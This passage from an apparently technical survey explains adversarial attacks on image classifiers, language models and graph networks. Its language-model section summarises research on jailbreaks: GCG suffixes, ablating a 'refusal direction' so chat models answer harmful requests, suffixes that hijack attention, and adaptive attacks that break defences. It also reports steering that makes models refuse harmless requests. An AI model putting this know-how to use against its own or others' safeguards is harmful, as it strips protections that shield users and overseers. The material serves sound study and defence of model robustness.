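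But these are averages over many images. A single perturbation can exploit a quirk that has little to do with how the network classifies other images, as Nakkiran showed with attacks that fooled one network but almost no others trained the same way.

### Attacks made of recognisable things

An attack made of a faint pattern of stripes is hard to interpret. Attacks made of words or objects are easier to interpret, and researchers can sometimes predict these attacks from what they find inside a network.

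In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues used an attack to test whether a model relied on a particular neuron. They studied CLIP, which matches images with captions, and found neurons that respond to the same idea in photographs, drawings and writing. One neuron responded to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$". If CLIP used this neuron to recognise piggy banks, writing dollar signs across an unrelated picture should make CLIP label that picture a piggy bank. The researchers tried this on a photograph of a dog, and CLIP labelled it a piggy bank. They also stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified it as an iPod with 99.7% confidence.

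A paper label on an apple changes the image far more than the usual perturbation budgets allow, but a person still sees an apple, so the right answer has not changed. The attack is informative because the researchers predicted the result before they tried it, and it could easily have failed. But its success doesn't prove that this one neuron was responsible, because some other neurons in CLIP may also respond to writing.

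In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries Are Interpretability Tools* (2022), Casper and colleagues used attacks to form hypotheses about a network. They altered the internal values of an image generator instead of altering pixels directly, which produced perturbations containing textures and object parts that a person could describe. Such a description suggests a mistaken association, for example, that the network connects an object with the wrong class. The researchers tested these guesses by pasting an ordinary photograph of the object into other pictures, and in some cases this produced the predicted error. This test matters because the photograph was not optimised against the network.

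Even then, nobody knows how many mistaken associations the attacks missed. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper et al., 2023) dealt with this by planting 12 flaws in an ImageNet network. Each flaw made the network give a chosen wrong label whenever an image had a particular trigger, such as a small patch, a visual style or a natural object. The researchers then tested whether various tools helped people identify the triggers. Among seven methods that generate images from the network itself, feature-level attacks did best. Sixteen methods that highlight important pixels often failed, even on images that contained the trigger.

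Planted flaws give a clear right answer to test tools against, which natural flaws rarely do. But the researchers chose triggers that people can recognise and name, so the test favours tools that produce recognisable pictures. A network's own flaws may be harder to recognise and name, such as patterns that look like diamond stripes.

### When the attack is too weak

All of this assumes the attack finds something close to the most effective change. If it doesn't, the network looks more robust than it is, and the perturbation misrepresents what the network uses.

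When a failed attack makes a model look more robust than it is, the usual cause is gradient masking. A defence masks the gradient when it makes the slope an attacker calculates useless but leaves the adversarial examples in place. Rounding the pixel values, for instance, produces a function made of flat steps, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* found gradient masking in seven of nine defences, and broke six of the seven completely and one partly. For defences with a step like rounding, its attacks kept the step when computing the output but used a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient. For defences that changed the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random changes.

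A researcher should suspect gradient masking if a single large step beats many small ones, or if an attacker who can see the weights does worse than one who can't. Any failure is also suspicious when an attack has no limit on the perturbation, since it could replace the picture altogether. If random guessing finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none, the gradient attack has failed.

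Jetley and colleagues give a simple demonstration with AlexNet. They shrank each 227 by 227 ImageNet picture and enlarged it again before the network saw it. This blurs fine detail, and it seemed to stop most attacks:

| Picture shrunk to | Clean accuracy | Labels changed by the original attack | Labels changed when the perturbation is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not shrunk | 57.75% | 100% | 100% |
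| 200 by 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 97.65% |
| 150 by 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 95.65% |
| 100 by 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 88.30% |

The attacker had designed these perturbations for the network without resizing. Multiplying them by ten restored most of their effect, and even then the norm of a typical perturbation was only about 1.5% to 2.4% of the picture's norm. An attack designed for the resized network worked as well as the original attack had on the network without resizing. Coarse patterns were therefore enough to fool AlexNet too, although the third column alone might suggest that its weakness was confined to fine detail.

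The same caution applies to detectors. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slid a small mask across clean CIFAR-10 images and images altered by nine standard attacks. The network's predictions were much less certain for the attacked images, perhaps because those images lay close to a decision boundary. A detector based on this difference was more than 62% accurate in most tests and reached 96.5%. But an adaptive attacker could try to keep the network confident wherever the mask was placed. If that worked, the uncertainty would be a property of those nine attacks rather than of adversarial examples in general.

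Running a stronger attack, such as AutoAttack, is the obvious remedy. Another idea is to watch how an attack progresses, in the hope that its path shows whether the model is robust. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested this with three small networks and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pictures of clothing. One had ordinary training, and the others had adversarial training with $L_\infty$ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Each faced 20 steps of PGD:

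| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, budget 0.1 | Accuracy under PGD, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule found that the loss rose in nearly the same way in both adversarially trained networks, and contrasted this with the 60-percentage-point gap in the last column. But the loss curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the two networks were almost equally robust, so we would expect the curves to be similar.

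Durgule also measured how far the gradient kept its direction from one step to the next, where 1 means no change. At the first step, the average was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. The two networks had nearly equal accuracy under this attack, so a steady gradient is not a measure of robustness. An unsteady gradient can also make PGD less effective. Durgule did not run AutoAttack, which would show whether the second network is as robust as it seems.

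### Different computations with the same attack

Even a perfect attack starts from one input and explores only nearby inputs. Suppose a network recognises cats by ears or whiskers, whichever is clearer, so that its score is $\max(\text{ears},\text{whiskers})$. In one photograph, the ears count for 1 and the whiskers for 0.9. The gradient then depends only on the ears, so a single-step attack changes nothing else. But covering the ears completely would lower the score only to 0.9. The attack correctly shows how a tiny change would affect the score, but it wrongly suggests that the network needs the ears. An attack with many steps does better here, because the gradient switches to the whiskers once the ears have dropped below 0.9.

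More steps don't always help. Compare two networks with the scores

$$f(x)=x_1+x_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x)=x_1x_2.$$

The first model adds up two pieces of evidence, while the second requires both. When both pieces equal 1 in a photograph, the models have the same gradient. As an attacker lowers both pieces by equal amounts, the gradients keep pointing in the same direction, so the attacks follow the same path. Removing only one piece reveals the difference, because the first model's score falls by half and the second's falls to zero.

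A perturbation that makes a model classify a cat as a dog may not show which theory of adversarial examples explains the error. It could exploit a tilted decision boundary, a faint pattern that really does distinguish cats from dogs, or interference between overlapping features, and it may look the same in each case. Testing whether the perturbation transfers to other models can separate some of these explanations, as Nakkiran's experiments did, but Stevinson and colleagues showed that networks with differently rotated internal directions can share exactly the same best attack.

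An ordinary attack also can't reveal what a network ignores, because it searches for small changes that alter the answer. It would never find the picture of a terrier that a network confidently labelled "goose".

### Checks that make the inference sounder

An explanation of an attack is better tested by predicting the result beforehand, especially if the prediction names the class that the network will choose, because it is easy to find an explanation that fits a perturbation after seeing it. Jetley and colleagues fixed the class for each direction before they measured how images responded to it, and Goh and Cammarata's team expected "piggy bank" before adding the dollar signs. Such predictions also need controls. If any writing on a photograph of a dog made CLIP answer "piggy bank", getting that answer with dollar signs would not be evidence about the neuron.

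A correct prediction does not show which part of the network is responsible. To find out, researchers have to change something inside the network. For the dollar-sign attack, they could switch off the neuron and try again. If CLIP stopped classifying dogs as piggy banks but still classified most other photographs correctly, the neuron would be necessary for the error. If the attack worked just as well, the error would have to arise through another part of the network. Switching the neuron on with no writing in the picture would test whether its activity is enough to cause the error.

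Interventions can overturn an explanation even if it predicts attacks well. For example, overlap between class directions predicted attacks well, but networks stayed almost as easy to fool after Stevinson and colleagues removed most of it. Retraining is a less precise intervention but can also be informative. When Geirhos and colleagues made texture useless in the training images, the network's preference for texture largely disappeared, which suggests that the preference came from the data rather than the architecture.

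Finally, a pattern that appears under only one attack may come from the attack rather than the model. To check, researchers can vary the starting point, the budget and the norm, and add an attack that uses no gradients. The attacks that Jetley and colleagues compared all used gradients, so they could all miss the same things. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with a gradient-free attack would be.

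Researchers comparing attacks should examine what the perturbations do to the model as well as their pixels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made five universal perturbations for GoogLeNet by changing the order of the training photographs. The five had little in common pixel by pixel (no two had a cosine similarity above 0.1), but each fooled the network on most images. To tell whether they exploit the same weakness, a researcher would have to compare which classes they push images towards and which internal features they activate.

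## What attacks show about language models

Language models read text as a sequence of tokens. Engineers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and an attack that gets around this training is called a jailbreak. Many chat models are freely available, so researchers can change a model's activations during a jailbreak and see whether the attack still works.

### How text changes the problem

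PGD's small steps along the gradient work for pixels but not for tokens, because an attacker can only replace one token with another. The attacker can still use the gradient to choose replacements that are likely to help, and then test them. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the attack in most of the studies below, uses this method to search for an adversarial suffix, a short string added to the end of a request. The suffix usually reads as gibberish.

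Text also has no agreed measure of a small change. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) limited attacks by the number of tokens they added, which was ten for GCG. But the number of added tokens is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, since adding "not" to a question can reverse the right answer. Splitting the same words into different tokens changes nothing a reader can see, but *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that unusual splits lowered scores on a multilingual maths test by 21% for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 16% for one with 14 billion.

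Researchers usually measure attacks on language models by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers under attack. Refusals are harder to check than a classifier's labels because a model can word them in many different ways, and some replies begin with a disclaimer and then comply, so researchers often use another language model to judge the replies. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found that their judge agreed with people 98.65% of the time.

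### Which explanations carry over from images

Some text attacks exploit patterns in the training data, as Ilyas and colleagues proposed for images. Wallace, Feng and colleagues searched for short strings that would cause errors when added to any input (*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, 2019). In SNLI, one of their data sets, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For pairs where it does, the strings cut a model's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%, and they also caused errors in other models. Wallace and colleagues found that the models had learned biases in the data set, patterns that predict its labels but aren't what the task is meant to test. These patterns are made of readable words, unlike the faint patterns in photographs.

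Howe and colleagues adversarially trained text classifiers against GCG suffixes. Five rounds of training cut the attack success rate on several tasks from over 90% to under 20%, but none of the models reliably resisted when the adversarial string came at the start of the text instead of the end. Image networks trained on single-step attacks similarly failed against PGD.

The argument that many tiny changes add up does not apply directly, because a suffix makes a few large changes to the input. It could still apply inside the model, where each token becomes a list of thousands of numbers. However, an attacker can reach only the activations that some sequence of tokens produces. Superposition in the residual stream could also contribute. The suffix experiments described below do not settle this, because they track a few chosen directions and components and do not measure how much the model's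 features overlap.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the part of a chat model's activations that controls refusal. They ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream, $h$, at the tokens just after the instruction. They then subtracted one average from the other:

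$$r=\mathbb E[h\mid\text{harmful}]-\mathbb E[h\mid\text{harmless}].$$

This gives one candidate direction for each layer and token position, and they kept the one, $r$, that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions. They did this for 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they removed the part of the activations along $r$, the models answered many harmful requests they had previously refused. When they added $r$, the models refused harmless requests, such as one about the benefits of yoga.

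Removing the direction had little effect on the models' other abilities, changing scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 1.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. But a model can still refuse harmful requests without the direction. With it removed, Llama-2 70B complied with 62.9% of a set of harmful requests when it had no system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), but with only 4.4% when it had its default one.

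Later work found more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026) describes two studies from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising that a request is harmful from a direction for refusing it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, yet adding any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

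Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can also acquire a direction in their activations that affects whether they refuse jailbreaks. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) measured how training against jailbreaks had shifted a model's activations. Adding the average shift to the original model made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained model removed the defence. When the shift was added at the strongest setting, the original model also refused about 21% of harmless requests.

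### How suffixes suppress refusal

Arditi and colleagues also examined how an adversarial suffix affects activity along the refusal direction. They added one suffix to 128 harmful requests and gave them to Qwen 1.8B, a small model. Activity along the direction fell to about the level for harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length had little effect. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The eight heads that contributed most to the direction normally attended to the request, but with the adversarial suffix they attended mostly to the suffix. These results come from one suffix in one model, and Arditi and colleagues did not test whether the change in attention caused the jailbreak.

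Ball and colleagues made 10,000 suffixes for each of four models and tested each suffix on requests it had not been made for. They measured how far each suffix pushed the model's activations away from refusal. An increase of one standard deviation in this push multiplied the odds of success by 3.6 to 35, depending on the model. The similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix made for one worked on the other.

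The push is a weaker predictor than it appears from these figures. Ball and colleagues measured it with the suffix already in place, just before the reply, so it may partly be an early sign of the model's decision. Their interventions had smaller effects. As they predicted, suffixes were less effective when a request was reworded to bring it closer to the refusal direction, but the correlations were only −0.08 in one model and −0.18 in another. Searching for suffixes with a stronger push in Llama 3.2 raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting.

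Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, provide much stronger evidence about attention. Working mainly with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, they examined 1,000 successful attacks. A chat program places a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. When they stopped these tokens from attending to the suffix, nearly all the attacks failed. Blocking the suffix's other routes stopped the attacks only occasionally, so the result was not just a side effect of interfering with attention.

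They also did the reverse, copying the attention outputs at the fixed tokens from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. The two interventions show that this route is necessary for nearly all of these attacks and usually enough to produce a jailbreak.

Suffixes that dominated the fixed tokens more strongly also tended to work on more requests, with a correlation of 0.55. To test whether the link was causal, Ben-Tov and colleagues changed the search to favour suffixes that drew more attention. The average share of requests on which a suffix worked rose from 11% to 21% in Gemma 2 and from 2% to 9% in Llama 3.1. In Qwen2.5 it rose only from 35% to 39%, which is within the margin of error.

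Weakening the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's message to the fixed tokens cut attack success from 60% to between 9% and 24% in the three models. Scores on general tests fell by about two percentage points or less. But the researchers had made these suffixes without the defence in place, and an adaptive attack, designed to get past the defence, might do better. Adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues broke 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time, although the defences' original papers had reported almost no successful attacks (cited in Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Under Pressure*).

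Attention also matters when the attack is an image. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) tested images altered to make Qwen-VL, which takes both images and text, ignore the safety rules in its system prompt. The attacks succeeded 88% of the time. Increasing the model's attention to the system prompt, without changing the images, reduced the success rate to 26%. Because some attacks still worked, reduced attention is probably not the whole cause.

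### Signals of harm that survive a jailbreak

A jailbroken model may still detect that a request is harmful. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) compared requests that a model refused with successful jailbreak versions of the same requests, using 176 pairs for Llama-3 8B and 378 for Llama-2 7B. In each model, about 20 attention heads, mostly in early layers, contributed much less to refusal under attack. A similar number, mostly in middle layers, contributed more to refusal.

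To test the early group, Yin and colleagues gave the models harmful requests without a jailbreak and pushed the outputs of eight of its heads away from refusal. Llama-3 then complied 95% of the time and Llama-2 82% of the time. When they did the same to about 20 randomly chosen heads, the models complied only 4% and 10% of the time, respectively. Suppressing a few heads is therefore enough to stop a model from refusing most of these requests, although Yin and colleagues do not claim that real attacks work only in this way. The random heads are a weak comparison, because many of them may have nothing to do with refusal. A stricter test would use other heads that respond to harmful requests, of which they found 80 in Llama-3.

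The researchers also built a detector that reads the surviving signals. With Gemma-2B, it scored 0.976 on one set of attacks, where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms. The model's own refusals scored 0.270. Those attacks weren't designed to fool the detector, so an attacker who targets it might suppress these signals too.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) traced how features influenced one another inside Llama-2 7B and compared 30 jailbreak attempts with harmless requests. Attacks that changed the main paths of influence more were more likely to succeed, with a correlation of 0.46. But only four attacks succeeded, and a change of topic could also alter the paths. Switching off the three features that had increased most in each successful attack stopped none of the four. Wagle and colleagues suggest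 that the attacks spread their effects over many features, but the features they switched off may also have played no part.

### Whether larger models are harder to attack

Howe and colleagues attacked classifiers built from Pythia models with about 8 million to 12 billion parameters. On film reviews, the GCG attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. In a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 chat models resisted jailbreaks better than smaller ones. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, because larger models learn more from each attacked example.

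Comparisons between chat models are harder to interpret because the models differ in training as well as size. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success, but this is not statistically significant with only seven models. Attacks succeeded 62% of the time on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, but only 31% on a Llama model with 3 billion.

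In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak one another through persuasion, in more than 600 attacker-target pairings. Models that scored higher on a general test were better attackers, and success rates fell quickly once the target scored higher than the attacker. This is a correlation, and four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores predicted, perhaps because of heavy safety training. The trend may not apply to gibberish suffixes, which do not rely on persuasion.

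Increasing a model's size also helps more with some kinds of change than with others. *FLUKE* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 on maths problems with altered wording. The paper's measure of fragility fell from 10% to 2% for spelling changes between the versions with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, but only from 22% to 18% for negation.

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs. They compared GCG with ready-made templates that disguise a request, giving each attack at most ten steps:

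| Parameters in the Qwen2.5 model | Trillions of operations for 50% success, GCG | Success within ten steps, GCG | Trillions of operations for 50% success, templates | Success within ten steps, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

The compute needed for GCG rose 20-fold, but most of this increase doesn't reflect greater robustness. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each step takes about 15 times as much compute, and the attacker needed only about a third more steps. Ten steps is also a short run for GCG, which Howe and colleagues ran for up to 128.

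Training could greatly change a model's robustness without changing its size. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, after successive stages of training. Templates succeeded 50% of the time after training on example conversations, 67% after training on people's preferences and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. In another model, reinforcement learning aimed at safety slightly reduced the success rate of templates but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. The researchers think this is because the safety training used attacks in natural language, which GCG's suffixes do not resemble.

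Howe and colleagues also compared the computation needed for attack and defence. For every model size they studied, when the defender doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate by less than doubling its own. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so attacking large enough models might take more computation than defending them. That projection is based on classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters and assumes that attackers keep using the same kind of attack.

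## How attacks on graph networks work

People attacking graph networks, like those attacking language models, have to choose among discrete changes. An attacker can add or remove a friendship in a social network, but can't change it by 1%. A graph network's prediction for one account also depends on the accounts around it, so an attacker may be able to change the prediction without touching that account, an option attackers don't have with photographs.

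### Graph convolutional networks

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that link them. In Cora, a standard test set, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers and the edges are 5,429 citation links. Each paper has 1,433 features, which record the words it contains, and belongs to one of seven subject classes. The task is to predict the classes of most papers from a few labelled ones. The adjacency matrix $A$ records the edges, with $A_{uv}$ equal to 1 if papers $u$ and $v$ are linked and 0 if not.

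Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the model that most graph attacks target. Each layer of a graph convolutional network (GCN) gives every node a new list of numbers by combining the node's current list with those of its neighbours. If the rows of $H^{(l)}$ are the lists after layer $l$, and $H^{(0)}$ is the matrix of features $X$, then

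$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\big(\hat A H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\big),\qquad \hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

Adding the identity matrix $I$ links each node to itself, so the node keeps some of its own information. The diagonal matrix $\tilde D$ contains the number of links each node has, including the link to itself. The trained weights $W^{(l)}$ are the same for every node. The function $\sigma$ is a ReLU, except in the last layer, where it turns the scores into probabilities.

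A link between two nodes with $d_u$ and $d_v$ neighbours has weight $1/\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}$. For a paper with three neighbours, the weight is 1/4 for the paper itself, 1/4 for a neighbour that also has three, and 1/20 for a neighbour that has 99.

Each layer carries information one step along the edges, so a two-layer GCN's prediction for a paper depends on everything within two steps of it. This helps because papers tend to cite others on the same subject, an example of homophily. Trained on 20 labelled papers per class, Kipf and Welling's GCN classified 81.5% of Cora's test papers correctly, compared with 55.1% for a similar network that ignored the citations.

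An attacker can exploit the same dependence. Suppose a one-layer network computes a weighted sum of the evidence for the right class, and a paper and its only neighbour each have evidence of +1. Both weights are 1/2, so the total is +1. The attacker links the paper to two papers that had no links, each with evidence of −1. The paper's weight on itself falls to 0.25 and its weight on each of its three neighbours becomes 0.35, so the total drops to −0.10 and the prediction changes, even though the paper's text hasn't changed. If the paper had started with 20 neighbours like the first, the same two links would have lowered the total only from 3.1 to 2.7.

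### How graphs differ from images

Attacks on graph networks normally have an $L_0$ budget, which limits how many edges and features the attacker may change. The citation graph Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of papers, so an attacker who may add or remove five links has about $5\times10^{30}$ combinations to choose from. As with tokens, PGD's small steps don't work directly, because a link is either present or absent.

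Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, distinguish the node the attacker wants the network to misclassify (the target) from the nodes the attacker can alter. A direct attack alters the target, while an influencer attack alters only other nodes. For example, a fraudster might hijack some accounts to change the network's prediction for an account he does not control.

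A person can check that an attacked image of a panda still looks like a panda, but nobody can look at a graph with thousands of nodes and see which links are wrong. It is also hard to measure how similar two graphs are. Günnemann notes in *Graph Neural Networks* that even the edit distance between graphs is NP-hard to compute, so researchers mostly count the changes instead. A small number of changes does not guarantee that the correct answer has stayed the same.

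The test nodes are also often in the graph during training. In transductive learning, the training data includes every node's features and edges, and only the labels of the test nodes are missing. Changing a test node therefore changes the training data, so an attack on the graph also poisons the model. In inductive learning, the test nodes are added after training.

Researchers disagree about which setting gives a fair test. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a transductive model can be perfectly robust to evasion by memorising the clean graph and ignoring later changes. Such a defence would be useless for new nodes. Retraining on the attacked graph prevents this, but *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) argues that defenders can't notice poisoning. In its experiment, a GCN reached nearly 100% training accuracy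 on Cora even when all the labels were random. This may overstate the problem, since accuracy on held-out labelled nodes would still fall. However, a defender who has never seen the clean graph may not know what accuracy to expect. Evasion tests with inductive learning avoid both problems.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, classify attacks by the attacker's goal and knowledge. Three widely used ones differ as follows:

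| Attack | Goal | What the attacker knows | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | Misclassify one chosen node | The graph and the training labels, but not the model's weights | Before or after training |
| Metattack | Lower accuracy across the graph | The same | Before training |
| PGD on edges | Lower accuracy across the graph | Everything, including the weights | Before or after training |

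### Nettack

Zügner and colleagues' attack, Nettack, begins by training a simplified surrogate. It removes the ReLU from a two-layer GCN, which lets the two weight matrices merge into one, so the class scores are

$$\hat A^2XW.$$

For a target $v_0$ with original class $c_0$, the attack tries to maximise

$$\mathcal L_s=\max_{c\neq c_0}\big[\hat A^2XW\big]_{v_0c}-\big[\hat A^2XW\big]_{v_0c_0}.$$

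The surrogate misclassifies the target once this is positive. Nettack then repeats three steps until it has used up the budget:

1. For each edge that it may add or remove, it calculates what $\mathcal L_s$ would be after the change. Only the target's row of $\hat A^2$ matters, and a formula updates each entry of that row in constant time.
2. It scores the feature changes. The scores are linear in $X$, so changing feature $i$ of node $u$ shifts the loss by $[\hat A^2]_{v_0u}(W_{ic}-W_{ic_0})$ in one direction or the other. The first factor measures how strongly node $u$ influences the target, and the second how much the feature favours class $c$ over the original class.
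3. It makes the single change with the highest score.

The edge scores are exact for the surrogate model. Zügner and colleagues compared them with gradients and found that gradients often gave a poor estimate of the effect of adding or removing an edge, and sometimes had the wrong sign.

Two constraints are meant to keep the changes hard to notice. The first concerns the degree distribution, which is how many nodes have one link, two links and so on. In many real networks it roughly follows a power law, $p(d)\propto d^{-\alpha}$. Nettack fits one power law to the original graph, another to the altered graph and a third to both together, and computes

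$$\Lambda=2\big[\ell(\text{original})+\ell(\text{altered})-\ell(\text{both together})\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the fit. It rejects any change that would bring $\Lambda$ to 0.004 or more. Two independent samples from the same power law would fail this test 95% of the time, which sounds very strict. But the altered graph is not an independent sample. It shares almost all its edges with the original, so $\Lambda$ starts at zero and a few changes barely move it.

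The second constraint applies to added features. A new word must have appeared often enough alongside the words already in the paper. This is measured with a random walk that starts at a random one of the paper's words and moves to a random word that has occurred with it somewhere in the data. The chance of arriving at the new word must be more than half of the highest possible value. The most common changes to papers on neural networks involved words such as "probabilistic" and "bayesian" with this rule, but included "david" without it.

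Zügner and colleagues attacked 40 correctly classified nodes in each of five random splits of the data. For each target, they allowed as many changes as the node had links, plus two, and they retrained the GCN after each attack. They used two citation graphs and PolBlogs, a network of political blogs.

| Share of targets that the GCN still classified correctly | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
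| No attack | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Random links to nodes of other classes | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Nettack, through five neighbours of the target | 67% | 62% | 86% |
| Fast gradient sign method, adapted to graphs | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| Nettack, direct | 1% | 2% | 6% |

The direct attacks also transferred to models that Nettack had not used. On Cora-ML, the share of targets classified correctly fell from 84% to 17% for a Column Network, another design that combines neighbours' data. It fell from 82% to 2% for DeepWalk, which learns a description of each node without using features or labels. Direct attacks still worked when Nettack had access to only the 10% of nodes closest to the target, while influencer attacks needed about 75% of the graph and more changes.

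The budget in these tests is large enough to remove all of the target's links and add two new ones, so failure is less surprising than it would be for a faint change to a photograph. But Günnemann reports an evasion test in which Nettack could still change almost every prediction with a budget of half the target's links.

The size of the budget also explains why two studies seem to disagree about well-connected nodes. Zügner and colleagues allowed more than 100 changes for targets with more than 100 links, and only 5% of those targets survived attack. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) allowed between one and five changes. In over 453,000 experiments, they found that attacks on the best-connected nodes of undefended models succeeded only 5% to 28% of the time. They argue that the usual way of picking targets includes too few well-connected nodes,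 which makes attacks look stronger than they are.

Retraining on the altered graph did not help the models recover. With one change to the graph, Nettack succeeded against an average of 27.8% of targets when the model stayed fixed and 32.5% when it was retrained.

### Metattack

Nettack keeps the surrogate's weights fixed while it chooses changes, even if the victim will later train on the altered graph. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, take the effect on training into account. Their attack, Metattack, looks for an altered graph $G'$ that solves

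$$\min_{G'}\ \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(G')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(G')\big).$$

The attacker's loss $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ is low when the trained model makes many mistakes. Each possible $G'$ leads to different trained weights $\theta^*$, so the attacker has to know how a change of edge would affect the whole training run. If training takes steps of size $\alpha$ down the gradient, then

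$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA}=\frac{d\theta_t}{dA}-\alpha\frac{d}{dA}\Big[\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t,A)\Big].$$

This derivative starts at zero because the initial weights don't depend on the graph, and it accumulates during training. Combining it with each edge's direct effect on the final predictions gives the meta-gradient, the slope of the attacker's loss after training with respect to each entry of $A$.

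The attacker does not know the labels of the test nodes, so Metattack first trains a surrogate on the clean graph and uses its predictions as stand-in labels. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It trains the surrogate from new random weights for 100 steps on the current graph.
2. It computes the meta-gradient of the loss on the unlabelled nodes, using the stand-in labels.
3. It reverses the sign for pairs that already have an edge, because the only possible change there is to remove it.
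4. It adds or removes the edge with the highest score that satisfies the constraints, and returns to step 1.

Changing 5% of Cora-ML's 7,981 edges therefore takes about 400 training runs. These changes raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 24.5%, and on PolBlogs the error rate rose from 6.4% to 22.5%. DICE, a baseline that randomly removes links within classes and adds links between them, raised the two rates only to 18.0% and 11.2%, although it had access to all the true labels. On Citeseer, the attacked GCN did worse than a simple classifier that used only the papers' words, so using the citations now reduced accuracy.

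Zügner and Günnemann also tested whether Metattack lowers accuracy through the altered graph itself or through the weights learned from it. They changed 25% of Cora-ML's edges, then trained one network on the clean graph and another on the altered one. The network trained on the clean graph was 85% accurate on that graph and still 83% accurate on the altered one. The network trained on the altered graph was only about 50% accurate, even on the clean graph. Metattack therefore works mainly by corrupting the weights learned in training, so it is a poor choice against a model whose weights are already fixed.

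The attack also depends on access to most of the graph. When Zügner and Günnemann gave it access to only 30% of the nodes and let it change 10% of the edges, the GCN's error rose to 21.2% on Cora-ML but barely changed on Citeseer, from 28.5% to 28.7%. Memory also limits the attack, because the meta-gradient has an entry for every pair of nodes. An ordinary graphics card could handle graphs of about 20,000 nodes.

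### PGD on a relaxed graph

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, made small steps possible by pretending that edges can be partly present. They list every pair of nodes and give each a number $s_i$, which is 1 if the attack changes that pair and 0 if not. They then let each $s_i$ take any value from 0 to 1 and run PGD:

$$s^{(t)}=\Pi\Big(s^{(t-1)}-\eta_t\nabla f\big(s^{(t-1)}\big)\Big),$$

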